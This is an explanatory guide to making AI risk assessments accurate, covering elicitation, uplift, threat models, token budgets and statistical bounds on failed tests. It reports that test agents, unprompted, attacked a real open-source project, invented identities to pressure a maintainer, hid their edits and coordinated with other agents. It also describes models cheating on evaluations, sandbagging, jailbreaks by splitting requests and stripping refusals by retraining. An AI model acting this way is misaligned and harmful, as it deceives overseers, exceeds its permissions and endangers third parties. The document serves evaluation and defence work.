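# How to make AI risk assessments accurate, well elicited and current

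## What an AI risk assessment claims and who relies on it

An AI risk assessment is a written judgement about the harm an AI model could do or help someone do. Most cover general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, and focus on a few severe harms: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and systems that escape human control. Developers write them before releasing a model, and government institutes and outside testers write them too. The people who act on them usually cannot repeat the tests, so they have to judge the document itself.

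In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested leading models since 2023, published such an assessment, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI found that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. By the next day Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was telling organisations to reassess their resilience, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). But the models had run with their cyber safeguards off, and AISI warned that the result did not reflect how they perform in public use. The finding was about what the models can do, while a hospital manager who reads the NCSC's advice wants to know whether anyone will use such a model to attack the hospital and what would happen to the patients.

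### From capability to harm

To predict from a test result whether people will be injured, an assessor has to answer four questions. What can the model do when testers push it as far as they can? What will it do with its safeguards on? What do attackers actually do with it? And what harm follows? Safeguards are the measures that stop a deployed model from giving harmful help, such as refusals, filters and account monitoring. A correct answer to one question does not settle the next, because each depends on facts that the earlier test did not cover.

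In an invented example, a developer tests a model, Larch, on a simulated hospital network with its safeguards off, and Larch reaches the patient records in nine runs out of ten. The developer concludes that Larch can break into a poorly defended hospital without human help, which is correct and stays correct. The developer then tests the public version, which refuses 98 of 100 requests to attack a hospital, and wrongly concludes that criminals will get nothing useful from it. Within a week of release, a security researcher splits the attack into forty small requests that each look like routine maintenance, and Larch carries out nearly all of them. The developer now predicts a wave of attacks on hospitals, but none comes for six months because the gangs already buy stolen passwords cheaply and see no reason to change. A gang then uses Larch to break into two hospitals in one night. One hospital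 restores its records from offline backups by the next evening, while the other cancels operations for three weeks, a difference that no test of Larch could have predicted.

A risk assessment has to get from what a model can do to what it will do for the public. The research group FAR.AI, in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argues for testing a model both before and after the developer adds safeguards. The first test shows how much risk returns if the safeguards fail, and the second shows whether they work. The second test rarely gives a clear yes or no. For many models, the result is how much effort an attacker would need to get the model's help. AISI said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, that it had found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system it had tested, but the expert effort needed to get round them differed forty-fold between two models released six months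 apart.

A model's tendencies matter too, particularly when it acts with little supervision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates ability from propensity, because proof that a system can complete a task reveals little about when it will attempt it or whether its deployment would let the feared consequences happen. Tests can also miss more ordinary tendencies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes models that researchers had trained to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more reliable models.

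The test setting also limits what a result shows. AISI measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising and measuring attacks. Earlier in 2026 AISI noted that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tooling, and no penalty when the model set off an alert. Success on them is therefore evidence about attacking a network that nobody is watching, which is true of some real networks but probably not a large bank's.

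### The working vocabulary

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm. An impact assessment estimates the effects a model has or will have in the world. Readers easily confuse the two because both can appear in the same system card or model report, the document in which a developer sets out its tests and conclusions. Larch's nine runs out of ten came from a dangerous-capability evaluation, while the prediction of a wave of attacks was a poor impact assessment.

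Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best on a task. Testers do it through prompts, tools, repeated attempts, further training, or a scaffold, which is software around the model that lets it plan, use tools and work through many steps. Testers who do too little of this under-elicit the model, and their result understates what it can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test measured and the performance more effort would have produced.

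A test can inform a judgement about harm only if someone has specified whose attack it represents. A threat model does this by describing who might cause a harm, with what resources and by what steps. Developers and regulators use threat models to set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they require stronger protection. Google DeepMind, for instance, identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets its thresholds at the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the non-profit evaluator METR compared the safety policies of twelve developers and found capability thresholds in nine. The most common threats were biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

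Many thresholds depend on uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the other resources they would have. AISI measured it by asking people without expertise to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is a fairly direct measure of uplift, but writing a feasible protocol is still well short of producing a working virus or causing harm.

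Uplift figures with different baselines measure different things, so a reader who compares them directly will be misled. AISI's comparison group had internet access. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons, as METR quotes it, compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI.

An assessor needs threat intelligence to learn what attackers are doing, because none of this testing reveals it. Companies, security firms and government agencies gather this evidence about real attackers. Bengio and colleagues use it to report that criminals and state-linked groups are using AI tools in cyber operations, a claim that rests largely on AI companies' analyses of their own users.

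### What a success proves and what a failure leaves open

A single genuine success at breaking into a simulated network shows that a model can do it, though it takes more runs to learn how reliably. A failure is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that the model did not succeed on that occasion with those prompts, tools and budget. The model may lack the skill. It may also have refused, given up with most of its budget unused, or had its instructions cut off by a bug, and a better-prepared tester might have got it to succeed.

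A single success proves that a model can do X, but proving that it cannot means ruling out every way of using it, including ways that nobody has yet thought of. No finite number of failed attempts can do that, although statistics can put limits on how likely success would be under the same conditions.

AISI says in its trends report that it may be underestimating the upper limit of models' capabilities, because it often cannot fine-tune the models (train them further on chosen examples), does not give them as much computing power as they could use, and does not always build custom scaffolds. A small contractor with two weeks surely works under the same limits, since even a government institute with early access to models does. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about red-teaming, in which testers act as adversaries and look for weaknesses. They write that finding no risk does not mean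 the risk is low, especially when the testers had little access or few resources.

A success can also mislead, because a model may pass an easy test without being dangerous. In a 2025 call for research proposals, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy asked for evaluations that could "rule in" a serious risk. These would be so demanding and so close to the real threat that a strong score would be compelling evidence that the model could cause serious harm. A virology quiz cannot provide that evidence. A low score offers some reassurance, but a high score mostly means that the assessor should run a harder test. Models can also succeed by cheating. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so someone has to check how the model reached the goal before counting the run as a success.

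Developers have already had to act on this asymmetry. Bengio and colleagues write that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Nobody had shown that the models would give such help, so they were acting cautiously on an inconclusive result.

### Who writes assessments and what hangs on them

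Developers produce the assessments that matter most when a model is released. They alone know what data they used, what went wrong in training and how internal tests came out, but they also have a product to sell. Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research are somewhat more independent but usually have less access. Academics and non-profit groups build test sets that others use. The UK and US AI safety institutes used several of these in their joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024.

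Government testing has spread since then. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, counts 11 jurisdictions with a safety institute or similar body. The American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has voluntary testing arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. Governments also test foreign models. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

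A company can use an assessment to decide whether to release a model and how well to guard it. OpenAI's policy is to hold back a model that reaches its "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and to require safeguards even during development for a model that reaches "Critical". Nine of the twelve policies that METR compared set conditions for halting a release, and eleven commit the developer to protecting the model's weights, the parameters that a thief would need to copy it. A company may also restrict a release because of what an assessment finds. After Anthropic found that its Mythos model could detect severe vulnerabilities in all major browsers and operating systems, it gave access to a group of organisations so that they could secure their own systems first.

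Governments use assessments differently. The NCSC's advice after the Zero Energy result is national guidance for people who will never see the test. The British government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a programme that is trying out frontier models to defend government networks, with AISI's findings as part of the background. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and developers may voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order creates no power to block a release, but its assessments can affect who sees a powerful model early, and outsiders may never learn how the agency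 reached its judgement.

The newest use of risk assessments is in legal enforcement. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing dangerous capabilities and to follow it, so a careless assessment may now create legal problems as well as technical ones.

### How the elicitation gap reached policymakers

Researchers knew by 2023 that a model's abilities can improve after its main training ends. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed five kinds of later improvement: tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding, picking the best of several solutions, and generating new training data. An evaluation done in January might therefore describe a weaker system than the one users had built from the same model by June.

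In March 2024 METR tried to measure how much further training and better tools improve a model's test results. It ran versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks in programming, research and reasoning. The raw model succeeded on about 5% of them. After OpenAI's own further training it succeeded on about 30%, a gain comparable to the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR then added better prompts, better tools and a second model that chose among possible actions, and reached 38%, though this last gain was not statistically significant. The results suggest that testing a model before its developer has trained it to follow instructions could miss most of what it can do, but that once the developer has done that training competently, considerable extra work adds little. METR treated this as tentative, since its tasks were not especially dangerous and it lacked full access to the model. It published guidelines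 for elicitation alongside the experiment, recommended a safety margin for later improvements, and urged the US government's AI safety institute to say more about elicitation in its draft guidance on misuse.

In November 2024, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive and other dangerous behaviour, made a broader complaint in *The Evals Gap* ("evals" is short for "evaluations"). The paper grew out of conversations with governments, safety institutes and developers. Apollo worried that policymakers and companies overestimated how many good evaluations existed and underestimated how long it takes to build them. Part of the problem was elicitation. Evaluators had no principled way to say how hard they had tried to draw out a model's abilities, and no way to put an upper bound on what it could do. Apollo pointed to jailbreaks, the tricks that get round a model's safeguards, which developers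 search for before release but users still find new examples of within hours or days. Apollo also admitted that it had struggled to draw clear conclusions from its own tests of OpenAI's o1-preview.

The idea spread quickly, at least in published documents. The same week, AISI published a template for "inability" arguments, which set out how a developer might show that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities. By December 2025, seven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison included a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities in testing.

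The terms "evals gap", "evaluation gap" and "elicitation gap" are easy to confuse. Apollo's "evals gap" is a shortage of good tests. Bengio and colleagues use "evaluation gap" for the difference between how a model performs in tests before release and how it behaves in the real world. The elicitation gap is a narrower problem than either, and an evaluator can shrink it just by working harder.

### Three requirements

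A policymaker can rely on an assessment only if the testers drew out what the model can really do and the results bear on real harm. If the testers fell short, the assessment will understate the model's abilities, and a developer may release the model with too little protection. If the results don't bear on real harm, the reader will mistake a break-in on an undefended simulated network for a sign of coming disaster, or a high refusal rate for safety, as Larch's developer did.

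The findings must also still hold when someone uses them. In April 2026 AISI reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December two models had broken into a much better defended one, which had no deliberately planted way in. The April report was accurate, but a security chief still planning around it in December would have had the wrong defences.

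## Drawing out what the model can do

Two teams can test the same model and report very different abilities because one gave it a single attempt on a small budget and the other spent a month building tools for it. Both results can be correct if each team says whose effort its test represents. Evaluators therefore need to decide which attacker they are representing before they work on prompts and tools.

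### Choosing the attacker

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) distinguishes malicious users by how well they can apply elicitation techniques, how much computing power they can get, and how much they know about the field, which determines whether they can write a good prompt and recognise a good answer. An assessor should also specify how much time and what access the attacker has. A user of the public service has to get past filters and account bans, while someone who holds the model's weights can retrain it in private. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models are likewise expected to match their elicitation to realistic attackers.

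Suppose the developer of Larch, the invented model from the hospital example, is worried about a criminal gang with two competent programmers, a month and $20,000. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, a hacking attempt in which the model could read and write up to 50 million tokens (short words or fragments of longer ones) cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average the gang could afford 2,000 long attempts, so the developer would learn very little about the threat from a test that gives Larch one short attempt. Many attackers will be limited less by the cost of running the model than by skill or access.

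An attacker's skill is harder to specify than their budget, because attackers can use other people's work. A gang that could never build a good scaffold may be able to download one. Davidson and colleagues similarly argued in 2023 that training a leading model costs tens of millions of dollars, but many more people can afford to improve it afterwards. The assessor should therefore base the gang's skill level on what it could find or buy during the period the assessment covers, even if no member could have invented it.

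An assessor with enough money can test for more than one kind of attacker. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) recommends measuring at both large and small budgets, since large ones show what a well-funded attacker could achieve and small ones show how easily everyone else could misuse the model. An assessor who can afford only one test should base it on the strongest attacker the assessment claims to cover, because a test built around a gang gives little evidence of what a state could do with the same model.

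### Getting a version that does not refuse

If a model refuses to answer, the tester learns about its safeguards but almost nothing about its ability. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports OpenAI's study of the worst that someone could do with gpt-oss, a model whose weights the company was about to publish. The ordinary version scored zero on a set of long-answer questions about biological threats because it declined to answer them. After OpenAI trained it not to refuse and gave it more practice in biology, it scored above the human experts. Removing refusals made no difference on the hacking tests, because gpt-oss had never refused those.

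A developer can supply a "helpful-only" version, which complies with nearly every request, and can switch off the classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous exchanges. Anyone with an open-weight model can remove its refusals through further training. Outside testers of a closed model need the developer's cooperation and often don't get it. They can use jailbreaks instead, but a low score may then mean only that the jailbreak was poor. They should at least report the number of refusals beside the score.

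### Setting up the experiment

AISI describes elicitation as partly science and partly craft. It wrote the protocol to make its own teams' experiments comparable. Most of the protocol is ordinary good experimental practice, which testers easily skip when a release date is close.

Testers first measure a baseline, which is the model's score with a plain set-up, so that they can tell how much an elaborate scaffold adds. If Larch solves 12 of 40 hacking tasks with the scaffold and four without it, the scaffold has added eight, but if Larch already solved 12 without it, the scaffold has added nothing. Testers also decide in advance how they will analyse the results. Then they run a pilot study on a handful of tasks, so that they can find problems, such as a scaffold that cuts the model off halfway through its answers, before much work is wasted.

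Under the protocol, testers should also develop their methods on one set of tasks and measure the results on another. Someone who rewrites a prompt thirty times against the same twenty tasks will end up with a prompt that suits those twenty, and the final score will overstate how well the model does on other tasks. Wallace and colleagues followed this rule in their hacking study. They trained the model on easier puzzles, used a second set to decide when to stop training, and kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

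Testers next look for what AISI calls egregious failures, in which the model fails for reasons unrelated to its ability. They find these by reading transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model did. AISI reviewed 6,390 transcripts for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* and found refusals and faulty tool use among the problems. If Larch failed nine tasks because a program on the test machine would not start, the testers should repair the program and rerun those tasks, as a determined attacker would.

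AISI's researchers report their failed attempts as well as their successful ones, so that colleagues don't waste a week on the same idea. This would also help outside readers. If an assessment lists eleven prompts that made no difference, readers get some sense of how hard the testers tried. Apollo Research had complained that evaluators had no principled way to express this. When national institutes tested agents together in 2025, AISI noted that small changes in method had greatly affected results in earlier joint exercises.

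The protocol leaves open how much elicitation is enough, and AISI still treats its more intuitive parts as evolving norms.

### Where the five-to-twenty-fold figure comes from

AISI's protocol justifies the effort of elicitation by citing research indicating that it can improve a model as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. The figure evidently comes from Davidson and colleagues, who devised a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, to compare improvements on very different tests. They measure the score of a model trained with compute C after adding a technique such as web browsing, then estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to reach the same score. The gain is C′/C. For example, a small model called Toolformer learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, and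 beat GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20.

Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain of *more than* 5, and some of *more than* 20. AISI presents those two minimums as a range, which adds an upper limit that the original did not have. The estimates are also less certain than a range suggests. The researchers ran no experiments and relied on other people's papers, whose authors may have chosen tests that favored their techniques. They had little confidence in any single estimate. One of the larger estimates, above 3,900, measured how much training a model to follow instructions improved its ability to follow them. The same training brought no gain on many other language tests.

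An assessor can't use the figure to correct a score, because a five-fold gain on a mathematics test doesn't indicate how many more hospital networks Larch could enter. The figure does show that cheap techniques can improve performance a lot. Some of the gains are probably already in today's baselines, since developers now train models to reason step by step and use tools before anyone tests them. This fits METR's GPT-4 experiment, in which OpenAI's further training had raised the success rate far more than METR's additions did.

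The table lists the main techniques roughly in the order a tester would try them. It reports compute-equivalent gains from Davidson and colleagues, except in the row on larger budgets, which uses AISI's hacking tests.

| Technique | Gain in a published case | Cost | When it is worth using |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better prompts | Over 26 from a few worked examples; over 9 from asking for step-by-step reasoning | No training, but 5 to 50 times the running cost | Always, and first, though with less left to gain on models that already reason this way |
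| Tools | Over 13 from a web browser, on factual questions | About 0.01% of the original training compute | Whenever the attacker would have the tool |
| Scaffold | Over 10 on a programming test | About 80 times the running cost, plus engineers' time | Tasks with many steps |
| Repeated attempts, with a checker to pick the best | Over 26 on a mathematics test, from 100 attempts | About 0.05% of training compute and 200 times the running cost | When the attacker can tell a success from a failure |
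| Larger budgets | About 8% of tasks solved only between 10 and 50 million tokens | About $10 per attempt | As long as the score is still rising |
| Further training | Over 67 on hard mathematics tests, from cleaner scientific text | About 10% of training compute, often far less | When the attacker could hold the weights |

How much a tool helps depends on the subject. In OpenAI's study, most of the improvement in biology came from web browsing and removing refusals. In hacking, the model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Scaffolds matter most on long tasks, partly because a model can only hold a limited amount of text in view, and once that space is full it cannot make use of a larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues therefore replaced the earlier part of each run with a summary that the model wrote. They deliberately kept the rest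 of their scaffold simple, so a more dedicated team could probably beat their results.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A model with a 5% chance per attempt has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a 92% chance in 50. A report that Larch "succeeds 5% of the time" may therefore understate the risk from an attacker who can keep trying.

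But attempts on the same task are often far from independent. Suppose Larch scores 5% across a hundred tasks because it always solves five and never solves the other 95. Its score is still 5% after fifty attempts at each task. Testers can distinguish this case from one in which attempts are independent only by running each task several times and reporting the results task by task, because the average score can be the same in both.

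The attacker also has to know which attempt worked. It is easy to tell whether a locked file has opened, but hard to tell whether a laboratory protocol is correct. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much this matters by letting models submit answers repeatedly, with and without being told whether they were right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, the extra submissions added 25 percentage points with this feedback and 9 without it. On three of the five sets of tasks, three or four submissions brought 90% of the total gain, so the first few extra tries take little compute and are nearly always worth including.

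Against a live target, each failed attempt may also alert the defender. If each failure has a 10% chance of doing so, and the defender then shuts the attacker out, Larch's overall chance of success at 5% per attempt never rises above about 34%, however many attempts the gang makes. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their hacking version of gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. They thought this might be practical for a well-funded group searching public software for flaws on its own machines, but likely to deter anyone trying to stay unseen on someone else's network. Assessors should set the number of attempts in a test according to which of these attackers they have in mind.

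### Larger computing budgets

A tester can also let each attempt run longer. This used to make little difference because models got stuck early. But AISI and the security-testing firm Irregular found that models released from November 2025 onwards could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budgets on hacking tasks. Each doubling of the token limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain costs about twice as much as the last.

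The token limit can have a large effect on a headline figure. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, estimated the length of hacking task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that leading models could complete with 80% reliability. The estimate was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit stops models from finishing the tasks that matter most to an assessor. One simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a limit below 30 million tokens. A low limit also understates progress, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. For models from the previous year, AISI's estimate of progress was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. A tester who keeps last year's limit to make the results comparable may miss much of what has changed.

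Raising the token limit does not help on every task. On a set of medical conversations, McFadyen and colleagues raised it from 16,000 to 10 million and gained 0.3 points. On advanced mathematics, a ten-fold increase added about 12 percentage points on average, though the gain varied widely between models and the test had only 12 problems. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, by running a program or trying an attack, and much less when it has no way to detect its mistakes. If that is right, high token limits are a higher priority for cyber assessments than for written questions about biology.

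The practical way to choose a budget is to plot the score against the tokens spent. METR (2026) advises that a plain score is adequate if the curve is nearly flat at a reasonable level of spending, but that the measure has to account for cost if spending more still raises the success rate. If the curve is still rising at the budget limit, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

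Irregular proposes a different guide, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As the token budget grows, this cost falls while longer attempts begin to succeed, then rises once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that fail anyway. AISI suggests setting the budget near the point where this cost is lowest. This seems right for a test that imitates a gang that watches its costs, but a government that needs to break into one particular network would spend well past that point, and a test that imitates it should too.

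Testers can save money by using short runs to decide which models to test with long ones. AISI's full set of hacking tasks requires five runs on each of 107 tasks, at 50 million tokens per run. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* shows that 20 runs with a limit of one million tokens are enough to tell successive generations of models apart. But the paper also reports that it is hard to predict which new tasks a new model will be able to solve, which is usually what an assessor worried about a particular attack needs to know.

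### Further training and OpenAI's worst-case study

The most expensive step is to train the model further on the dangerous subject. This makes sense when an attacker could get the weights, either because the developer publishes them or because someone might steal them. Testers may reasonably skip this step for a closed model that nobody outside the developer can retrain, provided they disclose the omission in the assessment.

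OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is the most detailed published example. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but had technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They then trained gpt-oss as this attacker might, using OpenAI's own best methods. They made one version that no longer refused harmful requests, a second with extra training in biology and web browsing, and a third with extra training in hacking. They compared the results with the best open-weight models of the time and with o3, a closed OpenAI model below the company's "High" threshold in both biology and hacking.

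The extra training helped substantially in biology. The retrained model still scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, and about level with it on tests by the non-profit SecureBio. It did somewhat better than the other open models on several tests, but remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The training helped very little in hacking. The model failed on every simulated network unless the testers gave it hints, and no additional technique raised its scores by more than four percentage points. Most of its failures were general ones, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon. OpenAI concluded that release would add little to the existing danger, and the findings contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

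OpenAI was judging its own product, but the study's design is still stronger than the usual practice of reporting how often an open model refuses, since an attacker can remove the refusals. The researchers listed limitations that might have led them to underestimate the model's capabilities, including small training sets and simple scaffolds. However, they did not retrain the rival open models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its competitors than it was.

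The conclusion about hacking is out of date. It rested on a model that could not keep a long task on track, a problem the best models now have much less. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a test on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although neither solved any in the hardest group. Astra is a closed model, but in July 2026 AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months that it had measured through most of 2025. Anyone repeating OpenAI's experiment today would start from a much more capable model.

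Researchers have also looked for safeguards that survive further training. One approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked well in open-weight models of proteins, but that the protection might not last if someone trained the model further. So an assessor can't assume that a filtered open model is safe without trying to train it further.

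### When a realistic test reaches real people

Real attackers have internet access, and AISI used to give it to its test agents too. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, staff then found that an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent had researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them into approving the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

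The evaluation consisted of 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, AISI found 19 actions against real people or organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this had depended on an alert person.

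The agents were trying to solve a simulated network, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led them to believe that no permitted solution existed. But some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation. AISI had switched off the developers' classifiers and given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. It is unclear how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

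Explicitly forbidding internet access can make a model less likely to attack projects outside its assignment. AISI later tested GPT-6 Astra in simulations, and Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the figures. The model attacked such projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they forbade it. But repeated attempts also make accidents more likely. At 0.4% per run, an evaluation of 122 runs would still have nearly a 40% chance of at least one such attack. Instructions also fail when they are wrong. Anthropic found four other incidents in which testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

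AISI therefore changed the test environment as well as the instructions. It is building controls into its cyber ranges to allow some network connections and block others, and staff must now justify internet access case by case. It is also adding monitoring that can stop an agent during a run, and checks to confirm that each task can be solved by the intended route. In early October it published an update on these security changes and the remaining work.

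The changes protect the public, but they also alter what the tests measure. An agent without internet access has only the tools that the testers installed, so its score may understate what an attacker could get from the same model. How much it loses probably depends on the task. In the gpt-oss results, browsing seemed to matter a lot in biology and hardly at all in hacking puzzles. But that was a weaker model, and a long attack on a network gives an agent many more reasons to fetch something online. Cutting off internet access can also prevent false successes. In July 2026 AISI described a model that had run code on an outside service to try to reach the evaluation system and cheat.

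A lower score after August 2026 could therefore mean a weaker model, a more restricted test or less cheating. Testers can separate these explanations by running an older model again under the new rules and comparing the result with its earlier score. They can restore some of the lost realism by giving agents a local copy of the software and documentation that attackers commonly use. But the copy will contain only what the testers thought to include, so a model that would have found an obscure tool on its own will still score too low.

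## Deciding what a failed test proves

Failing every attempt at a task does not by itself show that Larch cannot do it, though its developer will want to write that. A success would set a lower bound on Larch's ability, a level that it can certainly reach. To claim that Larch cannot do the task, an assessor needs an upper bound, a level that the model will not exceed, and has to say for whom and under what conditions that bound holds.

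*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example of a test score far below what the model could do. On CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of one common type. With a new scaffold from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt, about fourteen times as many, and all of them with repeated attempts.

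Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*. A very small model working alone confirmed none of the nine flaws the researchers had planted in a program, but a pipeline built around the same model found all nine. The improvement came mostly from the hand-built parts of the pipeline, so the result does not show that the model had a hidden ability. It still matters to an assessor because an attacker can also build such a pipeline.

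### Attackers and accidents

In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Joshua Clymer treats a capability evaluation as an attempt to set an upper bound on risk. The tester chooses a measure of the risk, builds a stand-in task that resembles the dangerous one or contains easier parts of it, elicits the model's best performance on that task, and extrapolates to the real risk. The assumptions the tester needs depend on whether the danger comes from a person or from the model's own behaviour.

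If the risk comes from a person, the tester wants to know the most that a human adversary could get from the model by building a scaffold for it or training it further. In what Clymer calls human-bounding elicitation, a red team takes the adversary's place. The bound holds if the team is at least as capable as the people it represents, which depends mostly on labour and skill. Clymer imagines a red team of 100 full-time contractors, which probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists who might try to misuse the model and is probably more skilled. The team cannot match every programmer in the world who improves AI tools, but it can use whatever they publish, just as the terrorists could. The developer has to repeat the comparison as the model and the tools around it improve. It must also keep the weights secure, or it will be unable to respond to what it finds.

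Larch might also do something dangerous that nobody asked for. For example, a hospital might use it for routine maintenance, and one night an unusual mix of error messages might lead it to start breaking into a supplier's network. Since there is no gang to outdo in this case, the testers need what Clymer calls generalization-bounding elicitation, in which they build a version of the model at least as dangerous as the real one might be in use, then draw out everything that version can do.

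Clymer describes two ways to argue for such a bound. Testers can prompt a helpful-only model, if they can show that they have listed the reasons it might underperform, such as a lingering reluctance to do harmful tasks or a habit of imitating how people work. They must also show that helpfulness training removed most of these behaviours and that the rest are unlikely. Alternatively, testers can train the model on the dangerous task itself. They then have to assume that whatever holds the model back in the test also holds it back during training, that the training penalises poor performance, and that the penalty is enough to change the behaviour. These assumptions can fail for ordinary reasons. It may be too expensive to produce enough good worked examples, or graders may not recognise a good answer because the model's best method is unlike anything a person would try. Clymer considers how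 well elicitation works to be a messy empirical question.

Models may also recognise a test or underperform in it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

The distinction matters in practice. During AISI's tests in July 2026, agents tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project without being asked to. Nobody could have predicted this from an estimate of a criminal gang's skill.

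### What ten failures rule out

Even a red team that matches its attacker perfectly has to allow for chance. If Larch has a probability p of breaking into the simulated hospital on each independent run, the probability of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰. This is about 5% when p is 26%, so at 95% confidence ten failures rule out only success rates above 26%. An attacker with a 26% chance per attempt would have a more than 99.7% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

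After n failures and no successes, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For more than about 30 runs, this is close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three.

| Failed runs, with no successes | Highest success rate still compatible, at 95% confidence | Chance of at least one success in 20 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | over 99% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 86% |
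| 100 | 3.0% | 45% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6% |

If every test run fails and attackers make as many attempts as the testers did, the results are still compatible with a 95% chance that at least one attack succeeds. To bring that figure below 10%, the testers need about 29 failed runs for every attempt the attackers will make. The gang with $20,000 could afford some 2,000 long attempts, so the developer would need about 57,000 failed runs, which would cost about $570,000 at AISI's average of $10 each. A large developer could pay that, but a small contractor could not.

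All of this assumes independent runs, which the testers do not have if one broken program makes every run fail.

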